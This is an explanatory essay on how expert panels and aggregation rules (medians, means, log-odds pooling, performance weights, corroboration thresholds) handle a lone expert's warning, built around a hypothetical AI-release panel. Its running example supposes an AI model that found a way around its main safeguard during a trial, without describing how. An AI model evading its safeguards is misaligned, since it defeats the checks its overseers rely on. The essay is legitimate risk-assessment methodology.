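# Handling lone dissenting warnings in expert elicitation about AI risk

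## How expert panels work and what counts as a lone warning

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting judgements, often probabilities, from experts when data are lacking. Conservation agencies use it to estimate threats to species, medical bodies use it to write clinical guidelines, and AI risk researchers use it to quantify harms that have not happened yet.

Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model. It asks ten experts to estimate the chance that the model, released with its planned safeguards, will cause a catastrophe within five years. Nine of them answer 1%. The tenth answers 60% and explains that the model found a way around the main safeguard in a trial she ran last week.

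Her answer is a lone warning, meaning a judgement by one or very few panellists that a risk is much greater than the rest of the panel thinks. It is also an outlier, an answer far from the rest of the panel's, whether or not she turns out to be right. Somebody at the company now has to decide whether to average it with the other nine, ask her to defend it, wait until a second person confirms it, or hold back the release on her word alone.

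Insurers can price fire cover using decades of recorded fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Developers also replace their models so quickly that experience with one is a doubtful guide to the next. Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, made the general case for consulting experts when such evidence is lacking. Helmer worked at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He argued that where no well-established theory exists, planners can either wait for one or make systematic use of the informed hunches they already have, and he thought the quickening pace of change was a reason not to wait.

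The experts' hunches may not be very good. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on expert performance and finds that experts do well at regular tasks with constant feedback, such as chess and weather forecasting. Risk assessment offers little regularity or feedback, and seniority and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well under uncertainty. So the company cannot settle the disagreement by asking whether the tenth expert is more eminent than the other nine.

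### The Delphi method

Helmer and his RAND colleague Norman Dalkey devised the best-known form of elicitation, the Delphi method, in the early 1950s. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes their first experiment, in which seven experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, on how many atomic bombs it would take to cut a country's munitions output by a given amount. The largest first answer was about 100 times the smallest, and by the last round the ratio had dropped to about three. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave their aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". Khodyakov, who runs Delphi panels at RAND, reports that he and his colleagues found about 20,000 articles that use or discuss the method, nearly two thirds of them in medical journals.

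In the Delphi method, panellists answer anonymously over several rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers and revising their own if they wish. The anonymity was a reaction against committee meetings, where the loudest person can prevail and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public. Helmer described a version with four rounds, which the ten experts would go through roughly as follows.

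In the first round, each expert writes down a probability without knowing the others' answers. The organisers then send the experts the median (the middle answer when all are in order) and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers. Here the median is 1% and the interquartile range runs from 1% to 1%, so the tenth expert learns that she is the only dissenter.

In the second round everyone may revise their answer, and anyone still outside the middle half must say why. If she stays at 60%, she writes up her trial, and the organisers give the panel a short, anonymous summary of her reasons. In the third round the other nine can move their estimates towards hers or keep them, and if she is still outside the middle half, she must explain why the opposing arguments have not persuaded her. In the fourth round the whole panel sees the criticisms of earlier reasons, and everyone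 can revise one last time. The organisers then apply an aggregation rule, the formula that turns many answers into one. Helmer used the median, which would stay at 1% here unless several of the nine had changed their answers.

The second-round demand matters most for a lone warning because it puts the burden of proof on the outlier, while the other nine never have to explain why they think 1%. According to Helmer, panellists without strong convictions moved towards the median, while those who felt they had a good argument tended to keep their estimate and defend it. This sorts people by conviction rather than evidence. An expert who has seen something alarming may still move down to 1% if they lack confidence, and a stubborn expert may stay at 60% without having seen anything.

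Still, the rule puts the dissenter's reasons in writing in front of everyone else, which a show of hands would not do. Gordon and Helmer (1964) went further in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They ran six panels with 82 respondents in all, and in the last round they printed the minority's opinion next to the majority's for disputed items. For example, most of one panel expected chemical control of some hereditary defects by 2000. The questionnaire printed that date beside the minority's objection that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach without first learning to grow one outside the womb. This was an early practice similar to the minority report, a written dissent issued with a panel's main finding.

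Gordon and Helmer also show how a panel can close a question early. After the second questionnaire, they judged that the panel had reached "a reasonable consensus" on 10 of 49 possible breakthroughs. They announced the agreed dates and invited objections only from people who differed strongly. Many later panels instead set a consensus threshold, the share of experts who must agree for a question to be declared settled. With a threshold of 80% or 90%, agreement among nine of ten experts would settle the question of the AI model in the first round, before anyone had read about the trial.

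Agreement reached in this way can be wrong. In Helmer's own worked example, a panel forecast the year in which a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ran as late as 2100. By the fourth round the median was 1990 and the middle half of the answers lay between 1985 and 2000, a narrowing that Helmer attributed to convincing arguments. No such machine existed by 2000. One bad forecast does not discredit the method, but it is a reason to assess whether a panel has converged separately from whether it is right.

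Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, note that many later studies simplify the method so that panellists see only an average and give no written reasons. This is the worst arrangement for a lone warning, because the dissenter is under pressure to move toward the average and has no chance to explain her view. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking every panellist for reasons, because people who give the same number may have different grounds for it. This advice fits the case of the ten experts well. If the other nine all relied on the safeguard that failed in the dissenter's trial, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seemed. Rowe and Wright also warn against adding rounds to force agreement among people who have fundamental grounds for differing.

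### The IDEA protocol

A newer procedure, the IDEA protocol, does not aim for consensus. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Researchers in Australia developed the protocol after their government asked for help with biosecurity decisions, and later tested it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out each step.

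Each expert first investigates the question independently, consulting any source and anyone except the other panellists. To estimate the probability of a single event, she gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then her best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people think about evidence on both sides before they settle on a figure. The ranges also help readers judge how much the experts disagree. If the tenth expert answered "5% to 80%, best guess 60%" and some of the nine answered "0.1% to 10%, best guess 1%", their ranges would overlap, and they would disagree less than their best guesses suggest.

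The experts then see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, who picks out contrasting results and asks what could make the true value high or low. To answer, the nine have to imagine how the model might do great harm, and the tenth has to imagine how it might not. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, test reasoning and share evidence. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these, usually by taking the mean.

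A mean is sensitive to extreme answers when the group is small. In their IDEA guide, Hemming and Burgman's team accept this, but advise analysts to bring outliers into the discussion and trim them only if they are clearly and uncontroversially incorrect. Rowe and Wright instead suggest using a median, or a mean that leaves out the extremes. The IDEA guide also advises analysts to publish the individual second-round estimates alongside the group figure. If nine experts answered near 1% and one answered 60%, readers could then see the outlier and ask about it.

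### Why one expert may stand apart

An expert could have arrived at 60% in at least four ways, and the people running the panel can't tell which from the number alone. Each requires a different response from them.

She may have private evidence. In the story, only she ran a trial. The nine votes against her then mean very little, because the other experts have not seen her evidence. Wintle and colleagues list a common failing of groups, which is that they tend to discuss what everybody already knows and pass over what only a few know, so her evidence may not surface unless someone asks for it. Once it does, the disagreement may quickly disappear, either because the others are persuaded or because she is.

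Or all ten may have read the same trial report, but she interprets it differently because she has a different model of the world. Perhaps she thinks that a system that can get round one safeguard will get round the rest, while the nine think the flaw is local and easy to repair. When a panel polarised around two values instead of converging, Helmer suspected that its members were using different data or interpreting the same data differently. Sharing documents will not resolve a difference in interpretation. Here the nine-to-one count does carry some information, though how much depends on whether the nine reached their view separately or learned it from the same few teachers and papers.

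A misread question looks the same from outside. The company asked about the model with its safeguards in place, but she may have answered for the model without them, and 60% could be a sensible answer to that question. Gordon and Helmer suspected a problem with the wording when one of their panels gave widely scattered dates for when personality-changing drugs would be in wide use. They reworded the item, and over the next two rounds the median fell from 2050 to 1983. The panel's membership had also changed, so they could only conjecture that the sharper wording had narrowed the range. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had similar trouble when they asked 76 people to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Agencies that collect the data had checked the fourteen questions for clarity beforehand, but two were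 still ambiguous enough to spread the answers widely.

Last, a lone warning may be a simple error. In the same reef study, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral-eating species, surveyors would count on average in a two-minute tow. One participant's best estimate was 60. Four days after the groups received their results, he wrote in to say he had meant 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. The tenth expert could have made the same kind of mistake, typing 60 when she meant 0.6%, in which case she was actually slightly less worried than her colleagues. Such an error is much less likely when the expert gives a reason for her estimate, which is one argument for always asking for reasons.

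A phone call can settle the last two cases in minutes. It would be foolish to delay a release over a typing error or to discard a trial result because it looked like one.

### A probability and an observation

The tenth expert has told the company that the chance of catastrophe is 60%, and that the model got round a safeguard in a trial last week. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) offers a useful way to separate these two claims. It places the material that decision-makers rely on along a scale from knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, to speculation, which has little or none. Delphi is a tool for the broad area in between, which Dalkey called opinion and where he thought any statement had a reasonable chance of being false.

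Her 60% belongs there at best. No one can check it today, and it is fair to weigh it against other experts' opinions. Whether the model got round the safeguard in the trial is a matter of fact, and there should be logs. It makes no sense to average her report of the trial with the views of nine people who were not present, or to let them outvote it. The proper response is to look at the logs and have somebody else run the trial again. This would be independent corroboration, which is support from a second person or test that does not rely on the first person's evidence or opinion. A colleague who is persuaded by reading her notes does not provide it, because he is relying on her evidence.

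An observation therefore needs to be handled differently from an estimate. It has to be escalated, meaning passed to someone with the duty to examine it and the power to act. It can also qualify as a credible concern, which is a warning that passes stated tests of content and competence, regardless of how many people share it. Confirming the observation would not confirm the 60% estimate, because the safeguard could have failed and the danger still be small. Most real warnings combine an observation and an estimate in a single sentence, and a panel that records only probabilities will lose the observation, which it could have checked.

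### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false alarm is a warning of a risk that is not real or not serious. A miss is a real risk on which no one acted, whether or not someone warned of it. Wintle and colleagues give the spread of the cane toad, an invasive species, as an example of a miss that someone had warned of. A writer named Froggatt clearly predicted it in 1936, but political and public pressure to release the toads outweighed his warning. People have nonetheless called the spread a failure of experts.

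False alarms are harder to identify than the definition suggests. If the company delays the release, repairs the safeguard and nothing bad follows, her warning will look like a false alarm to anyone who only counts catastrophes. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged this problem when they listed self-defeating prophecies among the possible objections to their work. Even if the company ignores her and nothing happens, that doesn't prove her warning was a false alarm, because she gave that outcome a 40% chance.

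The base rate is the share of examined cases that pose a real risk, before taking any warning into account. If two of every hundred models that came before such panels were dangerous, the base rate would be 2%. When it is that low, even careful people's warnings can be wrong more often than right, because there are so many harmless models to misjudge. Wintle and colleagues list neglect of the base rate among the common biases, in which people focus on the details of a case and overlook how often such things happen in general. The tenth expert may have done this after a startling trial. But the nine may have based their 1% on the record of earlier, weaker models, and nobody knows whether that record applies to a new kind of system.

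## What averaging does to one dissenting estimate

Suppose the company delays any release with more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. Its analyst has nine estimates of 1% and one of 60%, and needs to combine them into a single figure to compare with the 5% threshold. There are four common ways to do this.

| Aggregation rule | How the analyst computes it | Pooled figure | Delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
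| Median | Put the answers in order and take the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two | 1% | No |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and the lowest answer and average the rest | 1% | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds, take the *n*th root for *n* experts, and turn the result back into a probability | 1.6% | No |
| Arithmetic mean | Add up the answers and divide by the number of experts | 6.9% | Yes |

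In symbols, with $p_1$ to $p_n$ for the experts' probabilities, the last two rules are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_n}{n}, \qquad \text{pooled odds} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

An answer of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 60% is odds of 3 to 2. Multiplying together the odds from nine answers of 1% and one answer of 60%, then taking the tenth root, gives odds of about 1 to 60, or 1.6%.

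All four rows use the same ten answers, yet the company delays the release under one rule and goes ahead under the other three. This difference is easy to overlook because the rules often agree on whether something is more likely than not. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves that for two experts the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%, but nobody sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50%.

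### The case for each rule

The median is hard to move by mistake or on purpose. If the tenth expert typed 60 when she meant 0.6, correcting the error leaves the median at 1% but lowers the mean from 6.9% to just under 1%. A panellist who wants the release delayed for reasons of his own can push the mean over 5% by answering anything above 41%. Five of the ten would have to change their answers to shift the median. The drawback is that the median would still be 1% if four experts answered 60% in good faith.

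If a second expert joins the tenth at 60%, a trimmed mean that drops one answer from each end removes only one of them, and the pooled estimate rises from 1% to 8.4%. An analyst who uses this method has therefore, probably without noticing, required a second person to agree before a warning counts. The second answer has the same effect whether or not that person has any evidence of their own.

The arithmetic mean is the right rule when the experts hold rival views of the world, one of which is true. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging then gives the correct probability, if each expert is weighted by the chance that their view is the true one. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online forum essay, defends the mean on similar grounds when the reader knows that one of several experts is well informed but not which. If the company thinks each of its ten experts is equally likely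 to be the one who understands this model, it should use the mean, 6.9%. The mean also suits decisions based on expected losses, because these rise in proportion to the probability.

The mean's weakness is that when most estimates are near zero, one person can raise it a lot but can hardly lower it. The tenth expert's 60% raises the mean by 5.9 percentage points compared with an answer of 1%, whereas an answer of 0% would lower it by only 0.1. For rare risks, careless and strategic answers will mostly raise the mean, so using it will tend to produce false alarms.

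The geometric mean of odds is also called the logarithmic pool, because it averages the logarithms of the odds. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), its attraction is that it gives substantial weight to experts' very low probabilities. Suppose one of the nine changes his answer from 1% to one in a billion. The mean barely moves, from 6.9% to 6.8%, but the logarithmic pool falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. That drop is sensible if he has proved that the harm can't happen, but alarming if he is just overconfident. If he answers exactly zero, the pooled probability is zero too, whatever the other nine think. Forbidding answers of zero doesn't help much, because one expert can still pull the pool down sharply by answering one in a billion.

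The log-odds scale also weakens the warning itself. On that scale 50% is 0, 1% is −4.6 and 60% is just +0.4, so the most alarming answer on the panel raises the average only slightly more than an answer of 50% would. To bring the pooled figure up to 5% on her own, the tenth expert would have to be more than 99.999% sure of catastrophe. Some forecasters also multiply the average log-odds by a factor greater than one. Tammet and colleagues note that this adjustment, known as extremizing, has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. A factor of two would turn 1.6% into 0.03%, far below any panelist's estimate.

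In the discussion below the forum essay, one reader points out that medians and log-odds averages have consistently been more accurate than the mean on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting website. The same reader ran a simulation in which experts watch a situation develop and stop watching at different times. The more extreme forecasts tend to come from those who watched longest, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better. This seems a good reason not to use the mean for everything. But the Metaculus scores are totals over many questions, and a rule can have the best total while failing in the rare case where one person has seen something the rest have not.

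All four rules are wrong for that case. Suppose everyone on the panel started from a base rate of 1%, the nine have learned nothing since, and the tenth has correctly updated to 60% because of her trial. Tammet and colleagues give the rule for combining independent evidence when the experts share a starting point. For two experts, the analyst multiplies their odds and divides by the starting odds, to avoid counting the base rate twice. When the rule is extended to ten experts, the nine answers of 1% cancel out and the pooled probability is 60%. This result depends on the large assumption that she read her own evidence correctly.

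### Weighting experts by their past performance

An analyst can also test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which Colson and Cooke (2017) describe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Before the real question, each expert answers seed questions from their own field, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each seed question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

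Those three values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many seed questions, 5% of the truths should land in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out how the analyst measures the departure from this pattern:

$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

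Here $N$ is the number of seed questions, $s_k$ is the share of truths that landed in bin $k$, and $p_k$ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of $T$ at least this large by chance. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off at which the combined panel does best on the seed questions.

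The weights can be extremely uneven. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, all ten true values fall in the two middle bins, five in each, and the formula gives a calibration score of about 0.55. The second is overconfident, and six of the ten true values fall outside his 90% ranges, three on each side. His score is about 0.002, roughly 300 times lower.

Cooke designed the method for ranges on measurable quantities, but an analyst could apply the same weights to the company panel's ten probabilities. If the tenth expert scores 0.55 and each of her colleagues 0.002, and their ranges are equally narrow, she gets 97% of the weight and the pooled estimate is about 58%. If the scores are reversed, she has almost no influence and the estimate is 1%. So the method can stop an overconfident majority from outweighing a dissenter or remove nearly all of her influence, depending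 on how the experts scored on a test they took before anyone asked about the AI model.

That is fairer than going by seniority, but the test measures how well people judge their own uncertainty, not who has seen the evidence. The tenth expert could be the worst forecaster on the panel and the only one who ran the trial. Seed questions are also hard to find for a new technology. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest looking for measurements that someone has made but not published. For an AI panel, these might be unpublished safety tests of earlier models.

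Cooke and Goossens compared performance weights with equal weights in 45 early studies, and performance weights scored higher in 44. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they scored the results with the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the panel on the rest. Colson and Cooke recount that the first such tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and two analyses by Lin and Cheng disagreed with each other. Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time, as these researchers did, is biased against performance weights. When Colson and Cooke held back a fifth of the questions instead, they found performance weights ahead in 26 of 33 studies,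 and Cooke and colleagues later raised the count to 42 of 49.

Those results come from the method's developers, but the count is too lopsided for chance to be a plausible explanation. The weighted panels won overall because their ranges were narrower, even though their average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43, below the 0.54 for equal weights. Narrow ranges are useful for most purposes, but they have a drawback when a lone warning is about an unlikely disaster, because the disaster lies at the far end of the range.

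The weights can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues examined a 2018 panel on ice sheets that had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and recalculated the weights with every possible set of three questions left out. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and seven of them had weights ranging from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were left out. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts would take 1,546 judgements.

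Calleo adds that the answers to seed questions often share a cause, such as one unusual year affecting several regions, so an expert who misses one surprise appears to have failed repeatedly. In his simulations of such cases, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

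None of this makes equal weights the better default. Cooke and colleagues found that about three quarters of 530 experts would fail a standard test of calibration, and that the differences between them were much too large to be due to chance. But a company should be wary of ignoring a warning because the expert who gave it scored poorly on a dozen questions.

### The dispute over ice sheets

The sharpest published argument about outlying experts concerns how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea this century. *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) used Cooke's weights to combine the answers of 13 specialists. The combined middle estimate for 2010 to 2100 was 29 cm. The high-end estimate, which matters more to a coastal engineer, was 84 cm, with a 5% chance of being exceeded.

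De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, objected that only a few experts had produced the high-end estimate. The experts broadly agreed on the low end but disagreed widely on the high end, above all about West Antarctica. The performance-weighted figures for Antarctica were close to the highest individual answers because some experts with very high estimates also happened to have high weights. De Vries and van de Wal weighted all 13 experts equally and used a procedure less sensitive to extreme answers. Their middle estimate rose to 35 cm, but their high-end estimate fell to 53 cm, with a range of 38 to 77 cm reflecting the experts' disagreement. Dropping the highest and lowest answers changed the high-end estimate only slightly, to 52 cm.

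They also found a source of variation unrelated to the outliers. To turn three values per ice sheet into a full curve, an analyst has to assume a lowest possible value, which nobody had asked the experts for. Different assumptions moved the high-end estimate from 70 cm to 117 cm, more than reweighting the experts did.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, replied that their critics had misunderstood the weights, which came from seed questions, not from the experts' ratings of themselves. They also argued that the critics' procedure amounted to averaging the end points of the experts' ranges, which gives strange results when experts disagree. In a simple example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's range runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that neither expert believes.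 Bamber and colleagues tested this averaging on the seed questions of 33 panels, and it failed a standard calibration test in 18.

The reply makes a good case that 53 cm is not a trustworthy replacement for 84 cm. It is less convincing on the original complaint that a reader who saw only the 84 cm figure would not learn how much of it came from a few people. It is also still unknown which estimate is closer to the truth. A later elicitation, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), reported a middle estimate of 51 cm and a high-end estimate of 178 cm by 2100. These figures do not show that the outliers of 2013 were right, because they assume 5 °C of warming and are still opinions.

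### Two panels with the same average

If all ten experts on a second panel answered 6.9%, their mean would equal the first panel's. A report that gives only the mean would read the same for both panels, even though the company's next steps should be quite different.

On the second panel, everyone has the same moderate worry and nobody appears to know something the others don't, so questioning one member more closely is unlikely to help. The company can apply its 5% rule and delay, add safeguards against the risk in general, or pay for new research.

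The disagreement on the first panel shows the company that it should check the tenth expert's trial. If checking the trial settles who is right, the estimate will end up near 60% or near 1%, and either is far more useful than 6.9%. A week's work on the trial could help more than any refinement of the aggregation rule. Reporting the median would be even worse than reporting the mean, because the company could not then tell its panel from one in which all ten experts said 1%.

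Even a complete list of the answers will not show whether the dissenter is right unless it includes the reasons behind them. In one example from the discussion of the forum essay, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The tenth is wrong, and averaging would make the ticket look worth buying. In another example with the same numbers, the question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people work out from the length of the sequence that the chance is about one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

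### Reports that keep the disagreement visible

The simplest remedy is to publish each expert's answer. Bamber and Aspinall did this in the supplement to their ice-sheet paper, using charts that show each expert's range next to the pooled results under three weightings. Resources' *Quantifying Uncertainty on Thin Ice* reprints the caption to those charts. De Vries and van de Wal could challenge the 84 cm figure only because they could read the individual answers off the charts by eye.

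Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' best guesses about quantities are occasionally so far off that averaging more of them can make the result worse. He advises analysts to combine experts' full probability distributions instead. In one example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their best guesses averaged 533, but the true number was 200. The median of their combined distributions was close to 200.

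A chart of ten ranges shows that someone disagrees but not why. A report can include the reasons by grouping the experts by what they believe and naming the groups. The company's report might say that nine experts think the safeguard's flaw is local and put the risk at 1%, while one thinks it will spread to other safeguards and puts the risk at 60%. Bamber and colleagues say that when a panel splits into two schools of thought whose ranges do not overlap, the analyst would normally go back to the experts, because the question may be ambiguous or their knowledge may differ. Naming the groups makes such a split clear, but can exaggerate it if the experts' opinions actually vary continuously. Readers may also be able to identify the only member of a group, so the tenth expert should see the wording before the report goes out.

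A third format, leave-one-out reporting, shows the pooled result with each expert removed in turn. For the company's panel, leaving out any one of the nine raises the mean from 6.9% to 7.6%, and leaving out the tenth lowers it to 1%. Readers can see immediately that the decision to delay depends on one person. For the panel where everyone said 6.9%, every result would be 6.9%.

This works only if the analyst uses a rule that lets one person's estimate change the result. With the median, all ten lines would read 1%, which a careless reader might take as proof that the result is solid. De Vries and van de Wal's test has a similar limitation. Their estimate hardly changed when they dropped the extreme answers, but they had chosen a method that extreme answers hardly affect. Recalculating the performance-weighted estimate of 84 cm without each expert in turn would have shown more directly how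 much it depended on a few people. With Cooke's weights, the analyst should also test the effect of leaving out seed questions, since the 2018 panel showed that an expert can go from all of the weight to none when three questions change.

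## What requiring corroboration does to false alarms and missed risks

When a company's managers know that a decision to delay depends on one person, they will probably want a second expert to agree before they act. Requiring that agreement prevents many false alarms, but it also causes the company to miss some real risks. How many it misses depends mainly on whether anyone else on the panel could have seen the danger.

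Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out faint signals. It covers both false alarms and misses, and separates the quality of a person's evidence from their readiness to raise an alarm. Suppose a reviewer scores each AI model for how alarming it looks. Harmless models score 0 on average and dangerous ones 1.5, but the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap. If she flags every model that scores above 1.3, she catches about 60% of the dangerous ones (her hit rate) and flags about 10% of the harmless ones (her false-alarm rate). If she lowers her threshold to 0.5, she catches 84% of the dangerous ones but also flags 31% of the harmless ones. She is more willing to flag models but no better at telling the two groups apart. Only better evidence, such as a longer trial, would reduce both errors.

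### How many flags to require

Now put five such reviewers on a panel, each with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and each judging separately. Under an "at least *k* of *n*" rule, the panel raises the alarm when *k* or more of its *n* members flag the model. If each member flags with probability $p$, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

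with $p = 0.6$ for a dangerous model and $p = 0.1$ for a safe one. If one flag is enough, the panel misses a real risk only when all five reviewers miss it, which happens 0.4⁵ or 1% of the time. But all five stay quiet about a safe model only 0.9⁵ or 59% of the time, so there is a false alarm in 41% of safe cases.

| Flags required | Real risks caught | False alarms in safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% |
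| Two | 91% | 8% |
| Three | 68% | 0.9% |
| All five | 8% | 0.001% |

Requiring a second flag looks worthwhile here because it removes four fifths of the false alarms and misses only eight more real risks in a hundred. The two-flag panel also raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer real risks than a single reviewer. Marshall and colleagues (2019) give the general condition for this in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*. In a large enough group, pooling reduces both errors if the share of members required to flag a risk lies between their false-alarm rate and their hit rate, here 10% and 60%.

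The best number of flags to require also depends on the cost of each kind of error. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked this out for firms choosing which projects to accept, and the same mathematics applies to warnings. If 1% of 10,000 models are dangerous, requiring one flag instead of two catches 7.7 more of them and adds 3,248 false alarms, or about 420 for each extra catch. Requiring one flag is therefore best only if the benefit of acting on a real risk is more than about 420 times the cost of a false alarm. Two flags are best when the ratio is between about 31 and 420. For one flag to be best, the benefit would have to exceed about $42 billion if a false alarm cancels a launch worth $100 million, but only about $42 million if it starts an inquiry costing $100,000.

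In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a committee should require more votes when good projects are rarer. Marshall and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that a group should usually act on less than half the votes when the danger is rare or false alarms do serious harm. They differ because Sah and Stiglitz hold each member's error rates fixed, while Marshall and colleagues let members respond to the rarity by raising their own thresholds. Suppose the five reviewers become so cautious that each flags only 1% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. A majority rule would then catch just 6% of real risks, whereas acting on one flag would catch 67%, with false alarms in 5% of safe cases. If a company's reviewers already hesitate to speak up, also requiring a second flag corrects for false alarms twice.

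People also adjust to the voting rule. Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998), in *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, showed groups of five or seven people a noisy display and had each member vote on whether it contained a signal. The groups did best when a simple majority decided and worst when the vote had to be unanimous. Some members voted yes more readily as the rule became stricter, which partly offsets a strict rule but makes each yes vote less informative. However, everyone in these groups had looked at a display, while a lone warning often comes from the only person who has examined the risk.

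### When only one person could know

Suppose only one of the five reviewers knows enough to spot the flaw. She still catches 60% of real risks, but the other four flag at random 10% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous.

Under the two-flag rule, the panel now catches about 23% of real risks, down from 91%. When she flags a dangerous model, there is only a 34% chance that at least one of the others flags it too, and nearly all such agreement is accidental. These cases account for 21 of the 23 percentage points. In the rest, she misses the flaw and two of the others flag the model by luck. The company would do much better to listen to her alone. It would catch 60% of real risks, 37 points more than under the two-flag rule, while false alarms would rise only from 8% to 10% of safe cases.

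Real panels usually fall somewhere between these extremes. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs and magnetic resonance imaging*, a study of people reading lower-back scans, found that pooled readings were more accurate than the average reader's. They were also more accurate than the best reader's when the members were similarly skilled, but less accurate when skill differed too much.

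A company can require corroboration without a written rule, simply by making a warning pass through several levels of approval. Sah and Stiglitz describe a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, and a polyarchy, in which any one of several units can accept it. If a warning must convince a team leader, a head of safety and a chief executive, each of whom independently accepts 60% of real warnings and 10% of false ones, only 22% of real warnings will get through. If any one of the three can accept it, 94% will, but so will 27% of false ones. The hierarchy requires less reviewing because senior people see only what their juniors have let through. Sah and Stiglitz note that it is also the slowest arrangement, which is a serious drawback when the release is next week.

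### What silence means

Whether four silent colleagues weaken a warning depends on how likely they were to notice the danger. Bayes' rule makes this precise. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by how much more likely the evidence is if the risk is real:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the risk is real})}{P(\text{evidence if it is not})}$$

With a base rate of 1%, the odds that a model is dangerous start at 1 to 99. A flag is six times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one (60% against 10%), so one flag raises the odds to 6 to 99, a probability of 5.7%. If nobody else could have known about the danger, the probability stays at 5.7%.

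Suppose four equally informed colleagues examined the same evidence and flagged nothing. Each would have stayed silent 40% of the time if the risk were real and 90% of the time if it were not, so each silence multiplies the odds that the risk is real by 0.44. Four silences multiply them by 0.039, and the probability drops to about 0.2%, which is lower than the 1% the company started with, despite the alarm. The earlier ratio of 420 comes from the same result, expressed as odds of about 1 to 420.

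The probability that the danger is real is therefore 5.7% or 0.2% after the same flag, even though the tally is one against four in both cases. In most cases, the colleagues' silence puts the probability somewhere in between. If each colleague had only a 20% chance of spotting the danger and the same 10% false-alarm rate, it would be 3.6%.

People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Suppose the four colleagues are as well informed as she is, but each speaks up only half the time when they think they see a problem. The probability is then 1.8%, more than seven times what the company would calculate if it assumed they always spoke up. So before counting anyone's silence against a warning, the company should ask whether that person looked at the relevant evidence and would have spoken up if it had worried them.

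In the example of the ten experts, the other nine had not seen the trial, so their answers barely count against her report of it.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

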